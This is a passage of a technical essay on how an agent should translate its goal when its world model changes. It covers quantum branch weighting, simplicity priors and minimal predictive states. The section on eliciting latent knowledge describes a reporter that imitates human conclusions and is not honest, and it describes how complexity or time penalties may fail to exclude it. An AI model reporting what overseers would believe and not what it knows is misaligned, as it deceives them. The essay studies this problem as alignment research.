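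The agent can't avoid this by counting more carefully. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) gives three reasons why there is no definite number of branches. Decoherence selects a basis only approximately, and rotating that basis slightly can change the number of branches enormously while barely affecting their total weight. The number also depends on a choice of how finely to divide the state into branches. And branching is usually continuous, because much of it depends on position.

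The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Quantum Orthodoxy* that entropy also depends on a count of states, which depends on such choices, and that thermodynamics works anyway. He argues that the counts are so large that even a factor of a trillion can make little difference. He is right about entropy, because it is the logarithm of a count, and a factor of a trillion adds only about 28 to a logarithm that may exceed 10²³. He may also be right about the frequencies that counting predicts for a long series of measurements, which is what he had in mind. But the choice between A and B depends on the ratio of good branches to bad ones, and a factor of three was enough to reverse that choice.

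Other proposals count branches or worlds so that the count matches the Born weights. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes a rule by Simon Saunders that gives equal probability to branches of equal amplitude, but objects that the core postulates of quantum mechanics don't imply this rule. According to *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025), parts of the state with higher amplitudes generate proportionally more branches. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) describes a scheme with many worlds in each branch, where the fraction of worlds in a branch equals its Born weight. On these views, A has nine good branches or worlds for every bad one.

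### Deriving the weights from axioms

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality alone requires an Everettian agent to use the Born weights. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a theorem. For Wallace, an act consists of preparing a quantum system, measuring it, and handing out rewards that depend on the result. He assumes that the agent can deliver any reward in any branch, split a branch into others with any weights, erase the records of how it got a reward, and vary any act slightly. He also places six conditions on the agent's preferences.

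| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent ranks all available acts, without cycles. |
| Diachronic consistency | If the successors in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now. |
| Microstate indifference | The agent ignores details too fine to affect a branch's large-scale state. |
| Branching indifference | A measurement that changes nobody's reward makes an act neither better nor worse. |
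| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical state that each act produces, however one describes the act. |
| Solution continuity | Sufficiently small changes to two acts don't reverse a strict preference between them. |

The proof begins with a measurement that has two equally weighted results, plus and minus. One act gives a reward on plus, and another gives the same reward on minus. Afterward, the successors can erase the record of the result. If they do, both acts produce the same physical state, with the reward in half the weight and no reward in the other half, so state supervenience makes the acts equally good. Branching indifference implies that no successor minds the erasure. By diachronic consistency, the two acts are therefore equally good even without the erasure.

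Suppose an act gives the reward in a branch with weight 0.9. The agent's successor in that branch can split it into nine branches of weight 0.1, and branching indifference implies that this doesn't change the act's value. With the remaining branch of weight 0.1, there are then ten equal branches, nine of them with the reward. The agent must therefore value the act exactly as it would value a measurement with ten equally weighted results, nine of which give the reward. (Wallace's example uses weights of two thirds and one third.) In general, two acts are equally good if they give each reward the same total weight.

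Wallace then shows that the agent must care about every outcome with a weight above zero. If it didn't care about one of them, it also wouldn't care about an outcome of weight 1/N, for some large enough N. But N outcomes of that weight can make up everything that happens, so it would care about nothing. The agent therefore always prefers more weight on the better of two rewards.

The best reward has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. An intermediate reward has utility 0.6 if receiving it in every branch is as good as receiving the best reward in branches of total weight 0.6 and the worst in the rest. Replacing each reward in an act with an equally good mixture of the best and worst rewards shows that the agent ranks acts by their Born-weighted average utility. If B's reward has utility 0.6, the agent prefers A, because A's average utility is 0.9 and B's is 0.6.

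Branch counting cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency. The successor who made the irrelevant measurement gained nothing by it, yet the value of A rose from 5 to 7.5. Wallace defends branching indifference by arguing that branching happens constantly, that nobody can control it, and that there is no definite amount of it. He defends diachronic consistency by arguing that an agent in permanent conflict with its successors could not carry out any plan.

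*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) finds some problems in the formal argument and suggests corrections. A deeper worry is that the proof takes the branches for granted. Decoherence leaves small traces of interference between them, and the usual reason for ignoring these traces is that low weight means low probability, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. *Incoherent?* (2025) concedes that this reasoning would be circular if decision theory gave the only reason to ignore the traces.

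### Weights as degrees of care

Decision theory is normally used for choices whose outcomes are uncertain, but an Everettian agent can know exactly what will happen. In Greaves's example, Alice is about to measure a particle's spin. She knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down", so according to Greaves she has nothing to be uncertain about.

Greaves concludes that the numbers in the theorem measure how much the agent cares about each successor. Suppose you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets any food. If you like chocolate as much as you hate olives and you prefer to sign, you care more about the spin-down successor. Under the Born rule, you should care about successors in proportion to their weights. Wilson's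 *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* instead tries to restore objective probability by linking the physics to the metaphysics of possibility.

Greaves doubts that the proof could persuade someone who rejects the Born rule. The version she examined assumes that an agent doesn't care how a measurement is carried out. But one can measure a system directly, or couple it to a second system with many more possible results and measure that. These procedures differ greatly to anyone who counts branches, so the assumption contradicts their view. Wallace's later proof derives the assumption, but it relies on branching indifference, which the same person would reject.

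In her view, counting fails because the number of branches is undefined, and nobody has found another plausible and systematic alternative to the Born rule. She therefore accepts the rule as "something of a primitive". She compares this to ordinary self-interest. We can't prove that someone who doesn't care about their future self is being inconsistent, but we still think people have reason to care.

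### Preferences about the whole collection

Price objects that decision theory lets agents care about anything real. In an Everettian world the whole collection of branches is real, so an agent can have preferences about the collection itself. Maximising the Born-weighted average is one way to rank collections. If an agent's values rank them differently, following the Born rule would be irrational for that agent. On this view, the axioms restrict what the agent values as well as how it reasons.

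He supports this with an example about inheritance. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option leaves nobody worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair.

In the Everettian version, successors in seven branches take the place of the children. Six of them would prefer the larger sum and the seventh loses nothing, so diachronic consistency requires the agent to choose the unequal option. This assumes that each successor cares only about its own branch. If a successor still cared about equality between branches, it would turn down the extra $100, and there would be no conflict between the agent and its successors. But its preferences would then depend on facts outside its branch, which Wallace's conditions don't allow. Price seems right that the proof restricts values at this step.

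Greaves anticipates part of this objection. She accepts that an arbitrary ranking of whole collections could be consistent, but notes that classical decision theory also forbids arbitrary rankings of lotteries. Price replies that the cases differ because a classical lottery has only one outcome. In his example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg, and surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of the other one. The swimmer accepts a small risk of losing both legs. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with none. Most people would be less comfortable with this, and Price says he would feel no better if the copy woke up in a branch of very low weight.

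Price argues that in a world with one outcome, we can largely disregard an unlikely victim because that victim probably won't exist. In an Everettian world the victim certainly exists, so we need another reason to largely disregard a victim on a low-weight branch. Greaves suggests that there is less of a low-weight successor, although that successor is just as real. Price doesn't see why this should reduce anyone's concern.

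Wallace answers that an agent moved by these examples can change its utilities and keep the Born weights. Suppose it decides that 6 in every branch is as good as 10 in branches of total weight 0.95, with 0 in the rest. B then has a utility of 0.95 and A still has 0.9, so the agent chooses B and satisfies every axiom. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. The old values of 0, 6 and 10 described how the agent should gamble when only one outcome would occur, and someone has to decide whether to keep them when all the outcomes occur.

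An agent might instead refuse to accept suffering in any branch, however little weight the branch has. Wallace points out that this violates continuity. He adds that one could drop continuity and allow infinite disutilities, though the mathematics would be harder. More seriously, if every act leads to suffering in some branch, the refusal rules out every act. Price suggests a milder rule, that no successor should fall below some minimum just to give others a modest advantage, but even this would need some way to discount the tiniest branches.

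Wallace also considers a rule, suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, that values variety. A student slightly prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks why the student in a history branch wouldn't switch to physics afterwards. If the student would switch, the plan violates diachronic consistency. If the student wouldn't, "history as part of such a plan" is a different reward from "history", with a higher utility. Redefining rewards this way works for a few special cases, but Wallace admits that decision theory couldn't get started if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about.

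### Expecting and wanting

The philosopher David Albert devised a rival measure to show that an agent need not use the Born weights. His agent multiplies each branch's Born weight by his body mass in that branch, because there is "more of him" where he is heavier. If two branches have equal Born weights and the agent weighs 60 kg in one and 90 kg in the other, he weights them 0.4 and 0.6.

In *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), someone asks why fatness isn't part of the payoff. Albert replies that his agent would be indifferent between being fat for certain and being thin for certain, so fatness affects only how much each branch counts. Wallace objects that the agent would want its lucky successors to gain weight and its unlucky ones to diet, although the successors themselves wouldn't want to. The agent might hire minders to make them do it. This objection is a good reason to reject the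 fatness rule, but it doesn't apply to Price's agent if its successors share its concern for equality.

In the same discussion, the philosopher David Papineau distinguishes caring as part of wanting, which is up to the agent, from caring as part of expecting, which should respond to the world. Evidence gives the agent a strong reason to use Born weights for the second kind. Suppose it repeats a measurement 100 times, and one result has weight 0.9 each time. If we count every sequence of results equally, fewer than one in a billion contains that result 80 times or more, yet these sequences have over 99.9% of the Born weight. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) makes the general point that, under equal counting, almost all observers see the Born rule fail. An agent that counted branches would therefore lose its experimental reasons for believing in quantum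 mechanics.

Critics reply that this assumes the conclusion. Albert objects that a theory on which everything happens doesn't explain why we saw these frequencies rather than others. Adlam and Barandes argue that it gives us no reason to expect the same frequencies in future. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) answers that their comparison amounts to counting all sequences equally, and that collapse theories also have to postulate a law of probability. This seems a fair defence of postulating the Born rule. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) criticises the attempt to derive the rule, because nobody can show that a principle of rationality makes success more probable without already having a notion of probability.

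*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) presents a theorem, which makes no use of rationality, that the Born weight is the only one that meets certain stability conditions when branches divide further. That would explain why the Born average stayed at 9 when the count changed. But the theorem is explicitly not about how agents should distribute their confidence, and it doesn't establish how much they should care about anyone.

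Let φ send each quantum state to a probability distribution over classical histories, with the Born weights as probabilities. The translated utility of A is then 9, but this result depends on two decisions that the translation map does not settle. The first is to treat weights as probabilities, since the sensor equation compares the probabilities of readings and an Everettian model gives each reading only a weight. The second is to average U over the histories, which values many real outcomes as if only one of them would occur.

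There is a good practical case for both decisions. Wallace observes that an Everettian agent who follows the Born rule makes the same choices as an agent who believes in a single outcome and treats the weights as its chances. If the programmer was content with how the agent took risks under its old model, Born weighting will preserve that behaviour. But this relies on the principle that a change of physics shouldn't change the agent's choices, and the classical goal doesn't contain that principle. A programmer who accepted a one-in-ten risk of someone getting hurt might not accept the certainty that someone gets hurt in branches with a tenth of the total weight.

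## Choosing the simplest map

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. An agent with several prediction-preserving maps could likewise adopt the one with the shortest description.

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed this measure in the 1960s, as Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. For a programming language U,

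K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p. The programs are *self-delimiting*, meaning that the machine can tell from a program's own bits where it ends. The agent already has both world models, so we can let the program for a map φ read them without counting their length.

Small maps have short descriptions. A definite map for the two lamps takes eight bits, two for each of the four new states. A definite map for the corridor with five cells takes ten.

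Description lengths also yield probabilities. If programs are self-delimiting, the weights 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so they can serve as a prior in which each extra bit of description length halves a map's weight.

### Which language?

K depends on the language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

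K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove this, we put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for x. This gives a U program for x that is longer by c, the length of the interpreter. The same argument gives a constant d for the other direction.

Suppose the agent is comparing two maps, φ and ψ, and the description of φ in U is g bits shorter than that of ψ. In V, the description of φ may be up to d bits longer than in U, and that of ψ up to c bits shorter. The theorem therefore guarantees that φ also has the shorter description in V only if g is greater than c + d.

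*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected the complexity of an object to differ between "reasonable" languages by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but it does for the complete lamp map, which has only eight. *LT^2C^2* (2013) also says that the choice of machine matters for short sequences, and adds that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal.

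Such a machine is easy to design. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language identical to an ordinary one except that one very short program runs a chosen long program. For instance, the program "0" could output our favorite map, and every ordinary program could get a "1" in front of it. The shortest program for our favorite map would then be one bit long, and the shortest program for anything else would be at most one bit longer than before.

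Ruling out such languages as unnatural would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with short interpreters making a move more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that these moves would leave unchanged. No such distribution exists. Requiring a language to have a short interpreter on some reference machine instead "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

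Even with a fixed language, the agent may be unable to determine which map is simplest. Bédard proves that no program can compute K for every x. The agent can keep finding shorter programs, but a theorem of Chaitin's implies that any formal theory can prove lower bounds on K only up to some limit. If φ's shortest known program is longer than this limit, the agent can't prove that a rival map has no shorter program. It might pursue one goal for years and then switch to another because it found a shorter program for the rival map.

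### A bound for symmetric rivals

Let α be an automorphism of the old model, so that φ and α∘φ preserve predictions equally well. A program for α∘φ can consist of the shortest program for φ, the shortest program for α, and a fixed routine that composes their outputs. Hence

K(α∘φ) ≤ K(φ) + K(α) + c,

where c is now the length of the routine. We can also recover φ from α∘φ by undoing α, which takes another fixed routine. With c large enough for both,

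|K(α∘φ) − K(φ)| ≤ K(α) + c.

A simple symmetry can therefore produce only a small difference in length. When a program can read the old model, every symmetry of a small model is fairly simple, because the program can list all N automorphisms and pick one by its position in the list. This takes about log₂ N bits, plus the fixed code for making the list. The lamps have four automorphisms, so the position takes 2 bits. Even with a million automorphisms, it takes only about 20.

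Suppose that the shortest lamp map copies both bits, and that exchanging the lamps costs one more bit, as does exchanging "on" and "off".

| Map | Translated goal | Extra bits | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Lamp 1 on | 0 | 4/9 |
| Exchange the lamps | Lamp 2 on | 1 | 2/9 |
| Exchange on and off | Lamp 1 off | 1 | 2/9 |
| Exchange both | Lamp 2 off | 2 | 1/9 |

The simplest map is twice as probable as its nearest alternatives, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. An agent that adopts it outright would act as if it were certain to be right.

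The extra bits come from the way the agent stores its models. If it had stored the new lamps in the opposite order, the program that copies both bits would have translated the goal as "lamp 2 on". No label-blind rule can choose one of the four maps, so description length can choose one only because it depends on labels. This is an advantage if someone who knows both models has made the labels match, but otherwise the choice depends on an arbitrary storage order.

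### Length against accuracy

The shortest map sends every new state to the same old state, so all new states get the same utility and the agent becomes indifferent between them. One part of Colthurst's prior over utility functions instead measures the length of the translated utility function. This has the same problem, because the shortest utility function is a constant.

Requiring exact predictions usually excludes constant maps, but not always. For example, the old pump model without sensors has an exact map that sends every new state to the same mixture of idle and running. A program for this map can calculate the mixture from the old model and ignore the new one, so its length stays the same however complicated the new model becomes. A program that finds pump A in the new model can be short if that model has a variable for each pump, but it may have to be long if the model describes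 only atoms.

If no map is exact, the agent needs a rule for how much accuracy it may give up to save a bit. For example, De Blanc's corridor map contains the number 0.503, which takes about ten bits to write to three decimal places. Rounding it to one half would save most of those bits and barely affect the fit.

A *two-part code* sets an exchange rate. Imagine recording all the agent's sensor readings as briefly as possible, with the help of a translation map. The first part of the record describes φ. The second part lists the readings, in a code based on the probabilities that the old model gives them once φ has translated the state. In the best code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the total length is

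K(φ) − log₂ P(readings | φ).

An extra bit in the map is worthwhile if it shortens the encoding of the readings by more than one bit. Suppose a constant map gives each of two possible readings a probability of one half, so each reading takes one bit to encode. A second map is 20 bits longer, but for each input it gives a probability of 0.9 to the reading that occurs 90% of the time with that input. It needs an average of 0.47 bits per reading, so it becomes the better choice after about 38 readings.

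This is a sensible way to balance length against accuracy when the aim is to predict readings, but the agent's readings don't show what its goal was supposed to mean. The second part of the code has the same length for φ and α∘φ, whatever the readings are, so it can't help choose between them.

Choosing the simplest map can also erase a distinction that the goal depends on. Suppose the old model includes a sealed box that contains either gold or lead, and the agent wants it to contain gold. No sensor has ever responded to the difference. If describing gold in terms of the new model takes 30 bits, the shortest two-part code omits that description and translates every box as a box of lead. The agent then has no reason to put gold in the box.

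People could supply the missing data by labelling some new states with the correct old description. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge do this when they train a reporter on questions that people can answer with certainty.

### Penalties on complexity and computing time

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty for complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think about the world to predict what a person would conclude from the video, while the direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. If the developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, the translator needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs most of the human model.

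Their counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human simulator's length stays fixed because it depends on the human model, while the direct translator's length may keep growing. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the translator has to recognise people among those bodies. If the predictor instead uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer may make the translation longer, until the human simulator is the simpler reporter. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that the number of physical layers is limited. They also think that translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

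A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video even to answer one question, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables might still be slow, since it may have to consult many of them. But the simulator's task can become arbitrarily hard, because the world contains problems like encrypted messages, which nobody can decode in a reasonable time without the key.

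The penalty works only if the training questions include inferences that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message may not help, because it could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a suitable set of questions exists, and said that this counterexample left much more hope than their earlier ones.

When the human simulator is simpler and faster, several more elaborate remedies also fail. The Alignment Research Center discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would vary but be no more honest, and it would need little more code or time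 than the simulator.

Another proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter receives it, keeping only what is needed to answer a set of questions. The ideal compressor might contain a human simulator. It could compute which situations a person would consider possible, group those that give the same answers to the questions, and assign short codes to the probable groups. This discards everything that means nothing to people, so the code can be shorter than any that allows honest translation, but it also copies people's mistakes. The Center doubts that such a compressor would always be computationally feasible, and expects the best practical one to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

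Researchers disagree about how complex an honest reporter has to be. One view is that it can't be much more complex than the predictor. If the predictor knows something only when it uses that information to improve its predictions, the predictor must already contain the relevant calculation. The reporter then needs at most a copy of that calculation and a description of the human concepts.

The opposing view is that the questions people ask may require further calculation. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without working out whether the diamond is inside. That step is easy, but others could be arbitrarily hard, and there is no limit to the number of possible questions. The definition of knowledge is also too narrow for some of the cases that matter most. If a screen permanently blocks the camera, what happens behind it may make no difference to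 the predicted video. The predictor would then not count as knowing about a theft behind the screen, even if it represented the theft in detail.

For a question like "Is the diamond in the vault?", the first view seems more plausible, since the calculation is probably modest once the predictor has located everything. But even if that view is right, a complexity penalty may select the wrong reporter. If the predictor takes 10¹³ bits and the honest reporter needs only a thousandth as many, the honest reporter still takes 10¹⁰ bits, and a human simulator of 10⁹ bits would be shorter. *structural proxies*, an essay looking back on this research, still describes it as really hard to be confident of getting the direct translator.

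### Simplicity in induction and in translation

The best argument for simplicity is its success in induction. Solomonoff's method of prediction considers every program that could be generating the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Leike and Hutter note that if a deterministic program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the data's description length. Changing the programming language changes this limit only by a constant, so the method eventually works in any language.

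Simplicity can also exclude a huge number of strange translations. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, each with two lamps that the old model treats as interchangeable, and the goal is to have lamp 1 on in every room. Even if we ignore maps that exchange on and off, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to match the new lamps to the old ones. "Lamp 1 is the one nearer the door" is a short rule that covers every room. Most of the other matchings follow no rule, so a program has to list the choice for each room. A counting argument in Bédard's lecture notes shows that fewer than one in a thousand of these lists has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. The short rule is therefore nearly 1,000 bits shorter than almost all the alternatives, which is probably more than the difference made by switching between two ordinary languages. But "lamp 1 is the one farther from the door" is about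 equally short, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either rule to the other.

Agents don't use arbitrary languages either. People would build the rigged language, which describes a favorite map in one bit, only to make a point. An agent that learned its concepts by predicting the world probably has short descriptions for things like pumps and diamonds, and people have words for them for similar reasons. A programmer is also much more likely to have meant "gold" than "gold, except in room 417", which is a good reason to treat a map's shortness as evidence of what the programmer meant and give short maps more weight.

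In induction, however, the prior only has to provide a starting point. After some data, the odds between two hypotheses are

(prior odds) × P(data | first) / P(data | second).

If an unfortunate choice of language makes the true hypothesis 200 bits longer than a false one, but the true hypothesis predicts each reading better by half a bit on average, it catches up after about 400 readings. But two maps that preserve predictions equally well always give the readings the same probability. If the odds between them start at 2 to 1, they will still be 2 to 1 after a million readings, so any bias in the language is permanent.

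Leike and Hutter found that bias can also persist in AIXI, which gives shorter programs more weight in the same way. For any computable policy, they construct a prior in which deviating from the policy probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI gets no evidence against this belief while it follows the policy, and it never deviates if it expects the policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run in the language that produces this prior. So the choice of language has a limited effect on Solomonoff's predictions but can completely change what AIXI does.

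*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration can partly remedy AIXI's problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. If AIXI deviated from the policy once and no disaster followed, it would learn that its prior was wrong. But an agent that tried each of its rival goals in turn would get exactly the readings it expected every time, so it could not learn which goal was right unless someone told it.

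One could test a measure of simplicity on past changes of theory where people agree about the correct translation. For example, chemists who learned about protons went on calling the same metal gold, so a good measure should give the shortest description to the map that keeps "gold" referring to that metal. Success in many such cases would be some reason to trust the measure in a new one. This evidence would come from people's judgements about what their old words meant, so it would be weakest for concepts like Newtonian mass, where those judgements conflict.

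## Defining the goal on minimal predictive states

Description length depends on the language used. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the physics of chaotic systems, instead measures simplicity using only the probabilities of the agent's readings. It constructs the simplest model that predicts the readings as well as possible, and an agent could define its goal on the states of that model.

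### Grouping histories by their futures

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced *minimal predictive states*, also called causal states, in 1989. Each state groups together all the histories of readings that imply the same probabilities for all future readings. The agent can treat these histories as the same without predicting any worse.

For example, suppose a beacon is lit or dark at each tick. After a dark tick it is always lit, and after a lit tick it is equally likely to be lit or dark. Physicists call this the Golden Mean process. The probabilities depend only on the latest reading, so there are two predictive states, "just lit" and "just dark". Another agent might use a model with three states: dark, lit for one tick, and lit for longer. Both lit states give the same probabilities for future readings, so the grouping merges them and again leaves two states.

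Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that this grouping is the best possible. They measure the memory a grouping needs by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the long-run probability of one group. The beacon is lit two thirds of the time, so its two predictive states need 0.918 bits, while the model with three equally likely states needs 1.585 bits.

The proof compares the predictive states with any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well. If one of its groups contained histories with different futures, the agent would have to predict from a mixture of those futures, and would lose accuracy. Each group must therefore lie inside a single predictive state. The group then determines the predictive state, so the predictive states cannot have the higher entropy. If the entropies are equal, the predictive state also determines the group, and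 the two groupings differ only in their names. (All of this ignores sets of histories with probability zero.)

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the construction to systems with inputs, which for an agent are its actions. Two histories of actions and readings belong to the same state if they imply the same probabilities for future readings under every series of future actions. This definition doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. The current state, the next action and the next reading together determine the next state.

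The grouping uses only the probabilities of readings, so any two models that make the same predictions lead to the same states, even if one describes atoms and the other quantum fields. If the goal gives a number to each predictive state, the agent can keep those numbers when it switches models, without looking for a translation map.

These states also avoid the problem of symmetries, because their only automorphism is the identity. If α is an automorphism, every series of actions produces every series of readings with the same probability from a state s as from α(s). No two predictive states predict the same future, so α(s) = s for every s. According to *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011), one can recognise a finite model of this kind, without actions, by two properties: its current state and next reading determine its next state, and no two of its states predict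 the same future.

The guarantee has a serious limitation, because it covers only changes of model that preserve every prediction. For instance, the two-state and three-state cycles above are both minimal, but there is no exact map between them.

### Goals that survive and goals that disappear

Making the translation unique can leave some goals impossible to express, even when the predictions stay the same. In the example with two lamps, the sensor reports only whether the lamps agree, and neither of the agent's actions changes that. After the first reading there are two predictive states, "agree" and "disagree", and no utility function on them can express "lamp 1 on". The four rival translations disappear because the construction removes the distinction they differed on.

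Defining the goal this way can lose something the agent knew how to pursue. If the agent was certain that both lamps were off at the start, it could have worked out whether lamp 1 was on by counting that lamp's toggles. But the predictive state is "agree" whatever the count, so the agent would stop caring about the count.

Some goals do survive. For any series of actions and readings, let t be the row that lists, for each state of the old model, the probability that those actions produce those readings. Suppose the utility function is a weighted sum of such rows, plus perhaps a constant c:

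U = c + Σₖ wₖ tₖ.

If a map φ preserves the probabilities of whole sequences of readings, it turns each old row into the new model's row for the same series, so

U∘φ = c + Σₖ wₖ tₖ_new.

The right side no longer contains φ, so all such maps give the same translated utility. A goal expressible as a combination of predictions therefore has only one translation under these maps.

The goal may still concern something hidden. Take the pump that starts with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.5, with a gauge that reads "high" 90% of the time when the pump is running and 20% when it is idle. If the pump is idle now, the next reading is high with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If it is running, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The goal of having the pump running is therefore

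U = (P(next reading high) − 0.34) / 0.21,

which is 0 for an idle pump and 1 for a running one.

But the formula is safe only for states the old model can describe. If someone jams the gauge so that it always reads "high", the formula gives a utility of 0.66/0.21, or about 3.14, more than three times the value of a running pump. A high reading is never certain in the old model, so no exact map covers the jammed gauge, and the agent would need another way to value it.

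A predictive state is a group of the agent's own histories, so a goal defined on such states is still a goal about percepts, though a better one than a goal about the current image. Suppose the agent knows that a diamond is fake and that scratching it would reveal this. The agent then expects different readings after a scratch than it would if its history had led to a real diamond, so the two histories belong to different predictive states even if the agent never scratches anything. If no available action could ever expose a fake, the history that led to it belongs to the same predictive state as one that led to a real diamond.

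The goal of having gold in the sealed box disappears if no sensor will ever detect the gold. The goal of keeping a promise to someone who has died also disappears once nothing the agent could observe depends on whether it kept the promise. The goal of keeping cargo at absolute rest disappears too, but losing that goal may not be a mistake. The construction treats these cases alike, although many people would care about the promise and few about absolute rest.

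New sensors or actions can bring distinctions back, as the lamps illustrate.

| What the agent has | Minimal predictive states | Goals it can express |
|---|---|---|
| The old sensor | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | Lamps agree |
| The old sensor and a brightness meter | 00, {01, 10}, 11 | Also "as many lamps on as possible" |
| The old sensor and a switch for lamp 1 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | Also "lamp 1 on" |

The meter measures the lamps' total brightness, so when only one lamp is on, the reading doesn't show which one. The switch still lets the agent work out the state of both lamps.

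However, if the agent has already replaced its goal with one about agreement, discovering the switch won't restore the old goal. The new model distinguishes four states, but the agreement goal still assigns 00 and 11 the same value. The agent would do better to keep the original utility function and treat its failure to fit the predictive states as a warning that predictions don't determine what the function means.

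*What Is a Macrostate?* describes predictive states as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about a chosen set of observables. Whether a goal can be expressed in these states depends on which observables are chosen. A programmer could make "lamp 1 on" expressible by adding an imaginary sensor for lamp 1 to the list. But the agent would have to know what that sensor would read in each state of its new model, which requires knowing which lamp is lamp 1.

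### Smaller models of the same process

The minimal memory theorem compares only models whose states are groups of past histories. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) describes the class slightly more broadly, as models whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the past provides. Outside this class, smaller models can produce the same readings.

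Suppose a coin repeats its last result with probability 0.501. Heads and tails imply slightly different futures, so there are two equally likely predictive states, and recording the current one takes one bit of memory.

A different machine can produce the same series. Before each toss it decides either to copy the last result, with probability 0.002, or to toss a fair coin. It repeats the last result with probability 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.5 = 0.501, as required. If it makes each decision one tick early, it has to remember the last result only when it is going to copy it. Its memory contains "toss" with probability 0.998, and "copy heads" and "copy tails" with probability 0.001 each, so the memory's entropy is only 0.023 bits. The theorem doesn't apply to this machine because its memory contains a decision that nobody could infer from past tosses.

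Quantum memory can be smaller still. Two classical memory states are always perfectly distinguishable, even if they lead to nearly the same future. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) explains that a quantum model can store them as non-perpendicular vectors, which saves more memory the more alike their futures are. For this coin, the vectors are almost parallel and the memory's entropy is about 0.00002 bits. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (2011) proves that a quantum model needs less memory than the classical predictive model whenever the classical model stores more information than the past and future share.

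These differences matter for a goal such as "the last toss was heads". The predictive model has a state for it. The generating machine's memory usually contains only "toss", so it doesn't record the last result. The quantum memory has a different vector for each result, but even the best measurement identifies the result correctly with probability only 0.501. An instruction to define the goal on the smallest model therefore means little unless it specifies which models to compare.

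A good reason to choose predictive models is that an agent can work out its predictive state from its own history. But these states can be unstable. If the coin's probability of repeating were exactly 0.5, the two predictive states would merge, and the goal about the last toss would disappear. Distinguishing 0.501 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence would take about a million tosses.

Generating models can be unstable too. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) found the smallest generator for every process with two possible readings where each reading depends only on the one before. The generator takes one of three designs, depending on the probabilities. They also found that the gap between predicting and generating is largest when successive readings are almost independent, as with this coin.

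### Predictive states in trained networks

An agent built from a neural network might already represent its predictive states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. After any series of symbols, an ideal observer can calculate how probable each hidden state is. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal.

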